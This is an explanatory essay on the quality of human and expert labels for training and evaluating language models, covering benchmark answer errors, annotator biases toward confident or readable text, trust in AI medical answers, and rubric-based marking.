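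The organisers announced HLE-Rolling, a version they intend to keep updating. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) made their own corrections in *HLE-Verified*, reviewing all 2,500 questions for the Chinese company Alibaba. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the rationale separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and Alibaba's reviewers made the final decision. They accepted 668 items unchanged. For another 1,143, two independent teams proposed repairs and the reviewers settled on a corrected version. The remaining 689 are labelled with the reason the answer is uncertain and the kind of specialist who could resolve it.

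The 27% figure understates how much of the benchmark was sound. Some of the repairs changed only the rationale, which isn't used in scoring. The repair stage also covered just five fields, all scientific or mathematical, so doubtful questions in the humanities went into the uncertain group largely by default.

The scores give a better estimate of how many questions were changed. On the text questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% to 43.3% after the corrections. On those whose question or answer had changed, it rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. Since the other questions stayed the same, dividing the first gain by the second gives the share that changed, about 26%. Most of the other models' scores give almost the same share. About a quarter of the text questions therefore had a fault in the question or answer that somebody thought worth fixing, though some of these faults were only in notation.

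Among biology and medicine items that hadn't passed unchanged, 38% had invalid answers. When reviewers classified the fault in a biology answer, they almost always marked the answer as plainly incorrect rather than incomplete or ambiguous. Specialists also make mistakes that a generalist wouldn't. One computing question concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. It asked at what rate the second model accepts the draft if the two models are identical. The contributor answered "less than 1" because chips round numbers slightly differently from one operation to the next, but the question was about the theory, where the answer is exactly 1.

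The corrected answers may also lean towards what models tend to say, because models helped to find the suspicious items and proposed some of the repairs. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, some of which were tested, but there is no sign of special treatment. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, while the others gained between 7.8 and 11.5. The seven models in the main results rank in the same order before and after the corrections, so the original benchmark ranked them roughly correctly but overstated how much they didn't know.

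### Why hard questions collect wrong answers

Specialists make mistakes, but it would be surprising if they gave wrong answers to a quarter of the questions they chose themselves. Most of the excess errors probably come from the rule that models must fail the questions.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong reference answer. That is an error rate of 5%. The models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, and the filter removes those, leaving 190. On the 50 faulty questions, a model that gives the right answer counts as having failed, because its answer doesn't match. A model that gives some other wrong answer counts as having failed as well. So nearly all 50 survive, and the error rate among the surviving questions is 50 out of 240, or 21%. In general, if a share $e$ of the submitted answers is wrong and models fail a share $f$ of the sound questions,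 the share of wrong answers after filtering is

$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)f}$$

on the assumption that models never match a wrong answer by chance. The formula has an unpleasant consequence. As models improve, $f$ falls, and the share of errors rises even if contributors are as careful as before. With models that fail only 5% of the sound questions, just over half of the survivors would have a wrong reference answer.

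The real figures for Humanity's Last Exam fit this fairly well. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer and all of these got past the models, they would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions sent to review. This is a rough illustration, since some attempts were presumably new versions of the same question, but it shows that many wrong answers could reach review even if contributors were careful. The filter also rewards making a question unclear. A contributor who keeps rewording a good question until the models fail may stop at the first ambiguous version.

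GPQA's writers also had a reason to make questions hard, but they lost money if specialists couldn't reach the reference answer. A filter could keep only those of the same 240 questions on which two specialists independently agree with the reference answer. If each specialist has a 75% chance of getting a sound question right, about 107 of the 190 sound questions remain. If each has a 20% chance of making the same mistake as the writer of a faulty question, 2 of the 50 faulty ones remain. The error rate drops from 21% to about 2%, but the filter also discards 83 sound questions, and the fees for writing them are wasted. The calculation also depends on the specialists making their mistakes independently, so a misconception common to the whole field would pass the filter.

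The same problem can arise in training data. Developers who train a model on questions with known answers have a reason to drop the ones it already gets right, because the model would learn little more from them. Dropping them raises the share of wrong reference answers among the remaining questions, for the same reason as in benchmarks.

### Using models to find the mistakes

Having specialists recheck every question is expensive, so it makes sense to have models pick out the suspicious ones. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* on four existing datasets in which annotators had recorded whether a short text was consistent with a source passage. They ran four language models with four prompts each and averaged the probabilities assigned to each label. They flagged an item as suspect if the average favoured a different label from the recorded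 one, and treated it as more suspect the more confident the models were.

Two of the researchers then relabelled the disputed items without seeing the original label or the models' choice, and discussed the cases where they disagreed. They found that 6% to 21% of the labels in the test samples were wrong, depending on the dataset. In one case, the source passage described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016, and an annotator had marked "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with it.

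A little under half of the disagreements were mistakes in the data, and in the rest the models were wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds were mistakes in the data. A developer with a small budget for specialists can therefore have them check the disagreements where the models were most confident first. This is similar to the RLTHF procedure, except that here the models check people's labels.

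Correcting the test labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83%. The accuracy of DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on uncorrected labels from the same datasets, fell from 76% to 73%. On their main measure, it dropped from second place to eighth out of nine. DeBERTa-v3 had probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes, which the uncorrected test labels counted as right answers. In a separate experiment, reversing the most suspicious labels in the training data improved the trained models by up to 4%.

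Nahum and colleagues assumed that a label was correct whenever the models agreed with it, and never had a person check those items. It is therefore unknown how many of the errors the models caught, and the 6% to 21% is a minimum. The assumption also biases the corrected scores, because a label could only change in the models' favour. GPT-4 was one of the models used to flag labels, so some of its ten-point gain may be due to this bias.

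The task was also about as easy as checking can be, because the passage contained everything an annotator needed. Specialised questions are harder. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared six models' labels with those agreed by specialists in finance, law and biomedicine, using 200 items from each of five datasets. Of the four models without built-in reasoning, the best averaged 68.9%. These four scored up to 86.5% on contract clauses, but none scored above 47.5% on another legal dataset. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly lowered the average.

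If a model disagrees with the specialists on half of the items, its disagreements are not much use as a warning. Having three models discuss their answers raised accuracy, and by the final round they agreed almost perfectly. But the group still got some items wrong that one of its members had got right at the start, because models sometimes abandoned right answers or kept wrong ones. Near-perfect agreement after a discussion is thus poor evidence that an answer is right. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would no doubt score higher. Before relying on them for the harder legal labels, a developer has to measure with specialists how much higher they score.

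Better models may not remove errors that come from a misleading source. If the person who wrote the answer and the model that checks it both rely on that source, they will agree, and the error won't be flagged. In the ampoule case, FutureHouse noticed that AI research tools often give the same one-hour answer as the contributor. It traced this to an easily misread slide in a presentation on a California pharmacy board website, and suspected that the slide had misled the contributor too. A developer can only find such errors by having specialists check a random sample of the unflagged items.

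### When the annotator and the model know different things

So far the aim has been a correct answer. That isn't quite enough when a model will imitate the answer, because the model can learn a bad habit even from a correct one.

In a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who was then leading its work on RLHF, described a pre-trained model as containing a web of facts, some stored more firmly than others. He argued that fine-tuning on a modest number of examples doesn't add much to this web, and mainly teaches the model to turn what is already there into answers. The effect of an example therefore depends on whether the answer was already in the model, which the annotator who writes the example usually doesn't know.

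A pharmacist answering a question about an obscure drug interaction might add, from a paper she knows well, the exact percentage by which one drug raises the level of the other. If the model absorbed that paper in pre-training, her answer teaches it to recall such details when asked. Otherwise it has nothing to recall, and the easiest thing for it to learn is that questions like this call for an exact percentage, so it will give one next time even if the number is made up.

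A generalist causes the opposite problem. Asked about simvastatin and clarithromycin, a careful generalist might write that only a doctor could say. The model has very likely seen the drug label many times, so this answer teaches it to withhold information it has learned. If the generalist writes answer A instead, the model learns to contradict that information. Schulman noted that the same mismatch arises when developers train a small model on a larger model's answers, which is now very common. Like the pharmacist, the larger model can use facts that the small model hasn't learned.

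In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) tested the first half of the argument. They asked Google's PaLM 2 short factual questions, repeating each one many times with different examples in the prompt. They classed a question as unknown if the model never answered it correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions with correct answers, varying the share that were unknown.

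The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the others. As it learned them, it got worse at questions it could previously answer, roughly in proportion to the number of new facts it had learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of this decline, because by then the model had learned the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Leaving out the unknown examples also worked. But the model did better overall when the training set included facts that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others than when it was trained only on the facts it knew best.

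This is good evidence for the mechanism, although it comes from one model and from questions with answers of a few words. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in longer texts. The researchers fine-tuned a model to write biographies, using either its own earlier output or text it had written with access to retrieved documents. The text written with retrieved documents was more accurate, but the model trained on it made more factual errors. Schulman's argument predicts this result, which would disappoint anyone hiring specialists to make a model more accurate.

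A model may know an answer that it fails to produce. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David, Orgad and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using a model's internal activity, and compared this with a measure based on the model's outputs. Across three open models, the internal measure revealed 40% more knowledge on average. In some cases a model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, even though the classifier ranked that answer above all the wrong ones. So some questions in the unknown group of the 2024 experiment may have been ones that the model knew but failed to answer correctly. It is unclear whether training on those questions does any harm.

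A developer can find out what a model knows before deciding what to teach it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this for Llama 3. Meta took a passage from the pre-training data and had the model write a question about it, then answer the question several times without seeing the passage. A model judge compared the answers with the passage. Where the answers were consistently informative and wrong, Meta trained the model to decline the question. No annotator has to know the subject, because the passage serves as the reference. But the method inherits any mistakes in the passage and doesn't help with questions that no single document answers.

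Schulman's remedy was reinforcement learning, with rewards that make it worthwhile to admit ignorance. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. A model with probability $p$ of being right averages $p - 3(1-p)$ points from answering, which is above zero only if $p$ is more than 75%. The model can learn to answer when it is at least that sure, so the annotator doesn't have to guess what the model knows. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, observe that most benchmarks instead give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits ignorance. They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question.

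Marking under this scheme still requires expertise, because someone or something has to recognise a wrong answer to deduct the 3 points. If a generalist marks answer A as correct, the model earns a point for confidently giving dangerous advice, and answer B, which admits some doubt, may earn less. The scheme can work as intended if the marker has a specialist's reference answer. The pharmacist's exact percentage also does much less harm in a reference answer than in an answer for the model to imitate, because the model doesn't have to reproduce the figure and can say it doesn't know it without losing points.

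## What people reward when they cannot check an answer

An annotator who compares answers typically sees a question, two answers side by side, and a scale for recording which is better and by how much. Annotators paid per item have a reason to finish within a few minutes, but a careful comparison takes longer. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists to compare paragraph-length answers in their own fields. They reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. At $3.25 a question, they earned $6.50 to $13 an hour, so even specialists would have earned more per hour by reading less carefully.

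Suppose an annotator who knows nothing about how the body breaks down drugs has to compare the two simvastatin answers. Answer A's reason, that the two drugs treat different things, is true but irrelevant to whether they interact. Answer B leaves the patient needing to make a phone call. An annotator who cares a great deal about accuracy can still choose A, because they can't check the facts and have to estimate accuracy from the writing. This is reasonable with human writers, since someone who explains a drug clearly has often studied it, but it works less well with language models.

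Adding a term for appearance to Daniels-Koch and Freedman's formula shows what this does to the labels:

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-[\lambda\,(r_B - r_A) + w\,(s_B - s_A)]\right)}$$

As before, $r$ is the true value of an answer and $\lambda$ is the annotator's reliability. $s$ is how good the answer looks to someone who doesn't know the field, and $w$ is the weight the annotator gives to that appearance. Suppose B is better by 1 in true value and A is better by 1 in appearance. A generalist with a reliability of 0.2 and a $w$ of 1.05 chooses A, the worse answer, 70% of the time. A pharmacist with a reliability of 3 and the same $w$ chooses B 88% of the time.

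These numbers are invented, but they show why an average can mislead. If the correct answer also looked better, the same generalist would choose it 78% of the time. In a batch where the correct answer looks better in nine pairs out of ten, the generalist would get 73% of the labels right, which seems respectable. A developer who sees only that figure won't know that the generalist gets most of the pairs wrong when the incorrect answer looks better.

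### A confident tone

In an early experiment, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured the effect of one surface cue, assertiveness. The researchers had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added an instruction to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online, read the texts without seeing the instruction. One group gave each text an overall mark from 1 to 5, a second recorded the errors they found, and a third rated its assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

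The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in the assertive texts. They reported more errors in the unsure texts than in texts written without instructions about tone, while the researchers found fewer. The unsure texts tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowdworkers seem to have taken the hesitant tone itself as a sign of error, and roughly the same would happen to answer B.

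Overall marks also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68, but good texts may sound more assured anyway. The error counts are stronger evidence because the researchers varied the tone on purpose. However, the only standard of accuracy was the researchers' own checks, which they acknowledge weren't strictly unbiased. Inattention is unlikely to explain the results, because when Hosking and colleagues included texts that responded to a different prompt, annotators marked them below the other text in the pair more than 97% of the time.

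The texts were written by 2023 models, and it is unclear how strong the effect would be with current ones. Developers have since found similar biases in models used as judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for several, including biases toward assertiveness, citations, attractive formatting and specific details.

Not every surface cue sways people, though. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the choices of people and model judges on pairs in which one answer had an added flaw, such as flattery or vagueness. People chose the flattering answer about half of the time, so flattery made little difference on average, whereas model judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. People may also like length less than models do. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o and the human annotators disagreed on 419 test pairs, and in 248 of them the person had chosen a concise answer and GPT-4o a longer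 one. A developer therefore can't assume that generalists share every bias found in a model judge, or that replacing them with a model would remove their own biases.

### Trust in medical answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment much closer to the simvastatin case. *NEJM AI* published the paper in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on HealthTap, a telemedicine site, along with the doctors' replies, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions.

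Four physicians then judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate. A "yes" counted for 3 points, a "maybe" for 2 and a "no" for 1. The 56% of answers that received at least 10 of the 12 possible points formed the high-accuracy group, and the other 44% formed the low-accuracy group.

The researchers recruited 300 members of the public online, 100 for each of three experiments. In the main experiment, 96 people passed the screening, and each read ten questions with one answer apiece, without knowing who had written the answers. The answers were drawn at random from 30 doctors' replies, 30 high-accuracy answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. The figures below are average ratings from 1 to 5, except in the first row.

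| Participants' judgement | Doctors | Low-accuracy AI | High-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 87% | 95% |
| Found it trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.06 | 4.26 |
| Found it complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 3.77 | 4.03 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 3.85 | 4.00 |
| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.48 | 4.58 |

The low-accuracy answers scored above the doctors' replies in every row, but only the difference in understanding was statistically significant, so the others could be due to chance. People didn't noticeably mark down inaccurate medical advice, which is a problem if their ratings are used to train a model, but the experiment doesn't show that they prefer it to a doctor's. The high-accuracy answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' replies on validity, trust, satisfaction and understanding.

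The doctors' replies may have lost points for their style. Some are abrupt and badly punctuated, and one, about taping an athlete's fingers, is missing a closing bracket. Length doesn't seem to be the reason, since replies in the three groups averaged 47, 40 and 44 words, and neither length nor a standard readability score differed significantly between the groups.

The "low accuracy" label calls for caution for two reasons. An answer that one physician called accurate and the other three called "maybe" gets 9 points and lands in the low-accuracy group, although nobody called it wrong. The physicians also apparently knew they were rating a machine. Three of them later rated the doctors' replies too, again knowing the source, and scored the AI answers as significantly less accurate. Six other physicians rated both sets without knowing the source and found no significant difference. If specialists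 who didn't know the source thought GPT-3's answers as a whole were about as accurate as the doctors', it's less damning that the public did too. But the blind comparison covered all 150 answers, so it doesn't show how those physicians would have rated the low-accuracy group alone.

Participants also saw only one answer at a time. If they had seen two contradictory answers, they might have looked up the facts, or they might have trusted whichever sounded more confident.

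In another of the experiments, Shekar and colleagues asked participants whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer, and how confident they were in their guess. The guesses were right about half the time, as expected by chance. Average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether the guess was right or wrong. Spotting a machine's answer is a different task from judging a drug interaction, but if annotators are this unaware of their own errors, few of them will skip the right questions when rules ask them to skip those they can't judge.

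### What specialists look at

Xu and colleagues asked the specialists to choose between two answers to each question and justify the choice in a paragraph. The questions came from Reddit and covered seven fields, including biology, law and economics. Each pair contained either two human answers or one human answer and one from GPT-3. The researchers analysed 50 of the justifications alongside 50 written by crowdworkers for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project in which a model answered questions using web pages.

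Specialists mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their 50 justifications, and crowdworkers in 20. Completeness decided 12 of the specialists' choices and 6 of the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers more often based their choice on whether an answer was concise or gave specific details. One specialist rejected an answer about blood clots because it implied that blood thinners break clots down. They don't, but a generalist might assume from the name that they do.

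Completeness is perhaps even harder for a generalist to judge than accuracy. An annotator who suspects a statement is false can look it up, but when an answer leaves something out, there is no statement to check. In one pair of answers about why men go bald on top, the first gave hormonal and environmental causes and the second gave only a theory involving hormones. A specialist preferred the first but pointed out that both had omitted genetics.

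The comparison isn't entirely fair to the crowdworkers, who judged different questions and didn't have to justify their judgments. The specialists wrote about three times as much, which gave them more room to mention anything, including accuracy. A difference in what the two groups mentioned is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

Surprisingly, specialists favoured longer answers more often than the WebGPT crowdworkers did. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the specialists' choices 68% of the time, but the crowdworkers' choices only 52% to 57% of the time. For comparison, specialists agreed with one another on about 80% of pairs. Completeness mattered to the specialists, and longer answers have more room to be complete, which probably explains their preference. Developers who penalise long answers would therefore discourage padding, but also the thorough answers that specialists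 prefer.

Xu and colleagues also compared Reddit votes with specialists' preferences. When people had written both answers, specialists preferred the one with more votes 62% of the time, ranging from 40% in technology to 80% in history. Each field had only a handful of pairs, so the range means little. The average suggests that votes say something about quality, but a developer who uses them as labels should expect a specialist to disagree with a large minority of those labels.

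### Judging literary writing

Medical answers can be right or wrong, but for fiction it is less obvious that a specialist's judgement should count for more, and specialists and generalists can disagree sharply. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers with graduate training, most of whom had studied for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) at a leading American writing programme, to imitate passages by 50 well-known authors in up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task from the same instructions and sample passages. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own excerpts.

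For writing quality, the odds ratio in favour of the AI text was 0.13 among the MFA readers and 1.82 among the general readers. A value of 1 would mean no preference. These ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them, because they divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If a share $p$ of choices goes to the AI excerpt, the ratio is

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

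By this formula, MFA readers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. A reward model that learned only this average preference would score the AI style 1.02 points below the human style if trained on the MFA readers' choices, and 0.30 points above it if trained on the general readers' choices.

Agreement was also higher among the MFA readers (kappa 0.41) than among the general readers (0.08), who agreed barely more than chance would predict. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that general readers have diverse tastes. Across thousands of comparisons, though, the general readers clearly leaned towards the AI text, so a developer who pools many such labels gets a stable result even though any two readers often disagree.

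The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the collected books of 30 of the authors, and the MFA readers came to prefer the AI excerpts. Their odds ratio for quality rose from 0.13 to 1.87, and they chose the AI excerpt about 58% of the time. The general readers' ratio rose to 5.42, and they chose it about 70% of the time. The MFA readers' preference changed partly because fine-tuning removed most of the clichés that had put them off in the prompted models' writing. But clichés accounted for only about 16% of the link between an AI detector flagging a text and the MFA readers disliking it, so these readers must have been reacting to other things as well.

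Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had the same 28 writers, now serving as expert judges, and 131 lay judges explain their choices. Lay judges often praised a text because it flowed well or was easier to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for very long sentences. The experts wrote longer explanations and discussed narrative voice, imagery and what the characters wanted. In one pair, an expert liked the first excerpt for its idiosyncratic voice and internet slang, while a lay judge preferred the second because the first had needed rereading.

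Readability could sway the experts too. After learning that they had sometimes preferred AI text, one writer admitted that they had looked mainly for readability and worried that they had picked the easier excerpt over the more original one.

### Where a generalist's judgement counts

Generalists should still judge some aspects of an answer, such as whether it is easy to follow. Most people who ask a chatbot about simvastatin aren't pharmacists, and an answer they can't follow is of little use to them, however accurate it is. A pharmacist may be a poor judge of clarity, because someone who already knows the subject can fill in a missing step without noticing. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor for both specialists and crowdworkers. Participants in the medical experiment were guessing when they rated validity, but they were reporting something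 they knew about when they said that they understood GPT-3's answers better than the doctors'.

The case for generalists is stronger in matters of taste. The MFA readers agreed with one another more than the general readers did, but they had trained in similar programmes and may have learned similar preferences there. They had also written the human excerpts, so each was comparing a machine's writing with a colleague's. A company that makes a storytelling app for the general public might reasonably prefer the general readers' labels. Coyne's account of annotators as representatives of the public applies here, so low agreement among them reflects the variety of the public's tastes.

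There are also reasons to give weight to the specialists' judgement. They have probably read more, so they may tire sooner of a phrase that charms other readers the first time. A chatbot will use that phrase with millions of people, many of whom may eventually tire of it too, and one reading of a 450-word excerpt doesn't capture this. Some questions about writing are also partly factual. Chakrabarty and colleagues showed readers the original passage and asked which excerpt was closer to the original author's style. General readers had no significant preference between the prompted AI excerpts and the human ones on this question, while MFA readers strongly favoured the human ones. This difference is harder to attribute to taste alone, since a reader can miss features of an author's style.

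The type of question matters more than the subject, since a single medical answer raises questions of several kinds.

| Question about an answer | Can a generalist judge it? |
|---|---|
| Is it clear to me? | Yes, and better than a specialist can |
| Does it respond to what the patient asked? | Usually |
| Does it keep to the requested length and format? | Yes |
| Do I like the way it is written? | Yes, though other readers may differ |
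| Is it true? | Only with a source they can find and understand |
| Does it leave out anything important? | Rarely, without knowing what belongs there |
| Is it safe to act on? | No, if that depends on the two questions above |

The question "Which answer is better?" combines all of these, and the annotator decides how much each one counts. Hosking and colleagues estimated those weights by comparing crowdworkers' overall scores with the errors that other crowdworkers found in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Answer B comes closer to a refusal than answer A does, though it isn't one.

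Gooding and Mansoor (2023) point out in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some comparisons are easy to label with confidence, for example when one text is ungrammatical. They consider human labels most useful for harder matters such as factual correctness. Generalists therefore give their most dependable labels on the easy comparisons, which help the developer least, especially now that models rarely make grammatical mistakes.

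Asking about accuracy separately helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues showed annotators texts that responded to a different prompt. The annotators correctly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the prompt. A bad first impression seems to have lowered their ratings of accuracy, and a good one could presumably raise the rating of answer A.

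In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), people with degrees in the relevant field marked the exact phrases or sentences that were wrong and explained why. With annotations like these, a generalist could record that answer A in the simvastatin pair was easier to read, while a pharmacist could mark as wrong the claim that the drugs don't interfere with each other.

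## Helping annotators judge answers beyond their own knowledge

Some specialised questions will always reach generalists, because a sorter mistook them for ordinary ones or the budget for specialists ran out. A developer can still help generalists judge the answers, with aids ranging from more time and a search engine to having two language models debate the answer in front of them. In the earlier formula, an aid should raise the annotator's reliability $\lambda$ or lower $w$, the weight they give to appearance.

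A common objection is that an aid can make annotators more confident without making them more accurate. Someone who spends twenty minutes reading about antibiotics will probably feel surer of their label whether or not they found the right page. This does harm because confident annotators don't skip the question or ask for help.

Annotators using an aid also have to be more accurate than a good model on its own. If the aid raises generalists' accuracy from 55% to 70% but the model is right 75% of the time, the developer would get better labels by using the model's answers alone.

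### More time and a search engine

The simplest aid is to pay annotators to spend more time on each answer and look up each factual claim. This should work for the simvastatin question, because the drug label is easy to find, but it gave little help to people who tried GPQA's questions from outside the field.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this aid with 106 UK freelancers. Each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability for each option.

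GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, and freelancers who had no further help were right 74% of the time after their research. At $17.50 a question, a developer would have paid each freelancer $840 for labels no better than the ones it already had from GPT-4. The questions were a hard test, though, because the researchers had written or adapted them so that searching for the exact wording wouldn't turn up the answer. Searching may help more with a question like the simvastatin one.

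The freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. The probability they gave to the correct option also rose on average, but that can happen without anyone catching a mistake. If research raised people's confidence in GPT-4's answer from 70% to 85% on every question, the probability they gave to the correct option would rise 15 points on the three questions in four that GPT-4 gets right and fall 15 points on the other, for an average gain of 7.5 points.

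Having annotators search before they see any answer might reduce this bias, but it would take longer because they would have to work out for themselves what to look for.

### A trusted reference answer

A specialist can instead write a reference answer once, and generalists can compare the model's answers with it. If a pharmacist has written "Don't combine these. Pause the simvastatin or use another antibiotic", anyone can see that answer A contradicts it. At the earlier rates, the pharmacist's ten minutes cost $18.50, however many answers the generalists check.

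This aid fails if the reference answer is wrong, as some were in Humanity's Last Exam, because a generalist has no way to notice. It can also fail if the answer is correct but incomplete. In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), physicians rated how well reference answers written by other doctors communicated risks. The answers were to 100 questions that patients had asked on K Health, a clinical platform. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.03 when the physicians rated each answer as a whole and 0.29 when they rated it sentence by sentence. A generalist who used such an answer as a reference would often be unable to tell that a warning was missing, and might even mark down a model's answer for including it.

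### Marking one thing at a time

Bologna and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether annotators judge more consistently when they mark an answer in small pieces. They added answers from GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B to the doctors' answers, which made 300 question-answer pairs, and hired six physicians at $25 an hour. Three physicians judged each answer on whether it was correct, was relevant and communicated risks. They marked some answers as a whole (coarse marking) and others one sentence at a time (fine-grained marking), for up to six sentences.

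The researchers calculated agreement on the sentence marks both directly, on a three-point scale, and after combining the marks into a yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer. An answer counted as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, and as relevant if any sentence was relevant. The table gives agreement as kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judgement | Whole answer | Sentences, three-point scale | Sentences, combined verdict |
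|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevant | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Fine-grained marking raised agreement on correctness, which makes sense because a false claim usually appears in a single sentence. Coarse marking was better for relevance, since a sentence of background may look irrelevant alone but useful in context. Neither method worked well for risks, since there is no sentence to mark when a warning is missing.

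The gain in agreement on correctness may be smaller than it looks. Bologna and colleagues used a version of kappa that assumes random guesses are spread evenly over the categories, but nearly all of the sentences were correct. Suppose two physicians each marked 96.5% of sentences correct and chose at random which ones to object to. They would agree about 93% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.90 on a three-point scale. So the high kappa could mean only that physicians rarely objected to a sentence, rather than that they objected to the same ones.

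The average scores are better evidence that the method helps. When physicians rated whole answers for correctness, they gave the doctors' answers 0.78 and the models' answers 0.92 and 0.93. When they rated each sentence separately, the doctors' answers scored 0.99. The researchers suspect that the doctors' whole answers received lower correctness scores because they were shorter and less elaborate than the models'. If so, even physicians rely partly on surface cues when they judge a whole answer, and rating single sentences reduces this reliance.

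Fine-grained marking took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for coarse marking. Marking three sentences instead of six took about as long as coarse marking, and the scores still correlated strongly with the full ones. Marking three sentences is therefore good enough for comparing systems, but not for approving a single answer. If one of an answer's eight sentences is dangerous, an annotator who marks three at random will miss it more often than not.

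Although agreement rose, confidence hardly changed, at 3.37 out of 5 for coarse marking and 3.40 for fine-grained marking. But the annotators were all physicians. Highlighting a sentence that says two drugs "don't interfere with each other" doesn't help a generalist judge it, although a single claim is easier to look up than a whole answer.

### Rubrics written by specialists

A rubric can list what a good answer should contain, which helps people notice omissions they would otherwise miss. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 health conversations, most of which were generated by models. A typical conversation has 11 criteria. Most criteria are written for a single conversation and describe what a good reply would include or avoid, while 34 consensus criteria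 apply across many conversations.

Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for harmful or misleading content. A model reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the reply meets it. The score for the reply is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 otherwise. Only positive points count in the denominator, so a perfect reply scores 1.

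*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a clinician describes a patient with haemophilia who is bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure keeps falling despite treatment. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician in the first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning intravenous fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. Dr. Info, a medical assistant made by the researchers' own company, mentioned fluids but gave no dose and didn't say to call for help, so its reply scored −3 out of 25. A generalist might not think of calling a rapid response team, but with this rubric they can see that the reply doesn't mention one.

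A similar rubric for the simvastatin question could have four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against taking the two drugs together | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Names muscle damage as the risk | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Lists warning signs, such as muscle pain, weakness or dark urine | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Says the combination is safe or tells the patient to continue as usual | −10 | −10 | 0 |
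| Total out of 20 | | −10 | 15 |

Answer A scores −0.5 and answer B scores 0.75. B loses points for leaving out the warning signs, an omission that few generalists would notice without the rubric.

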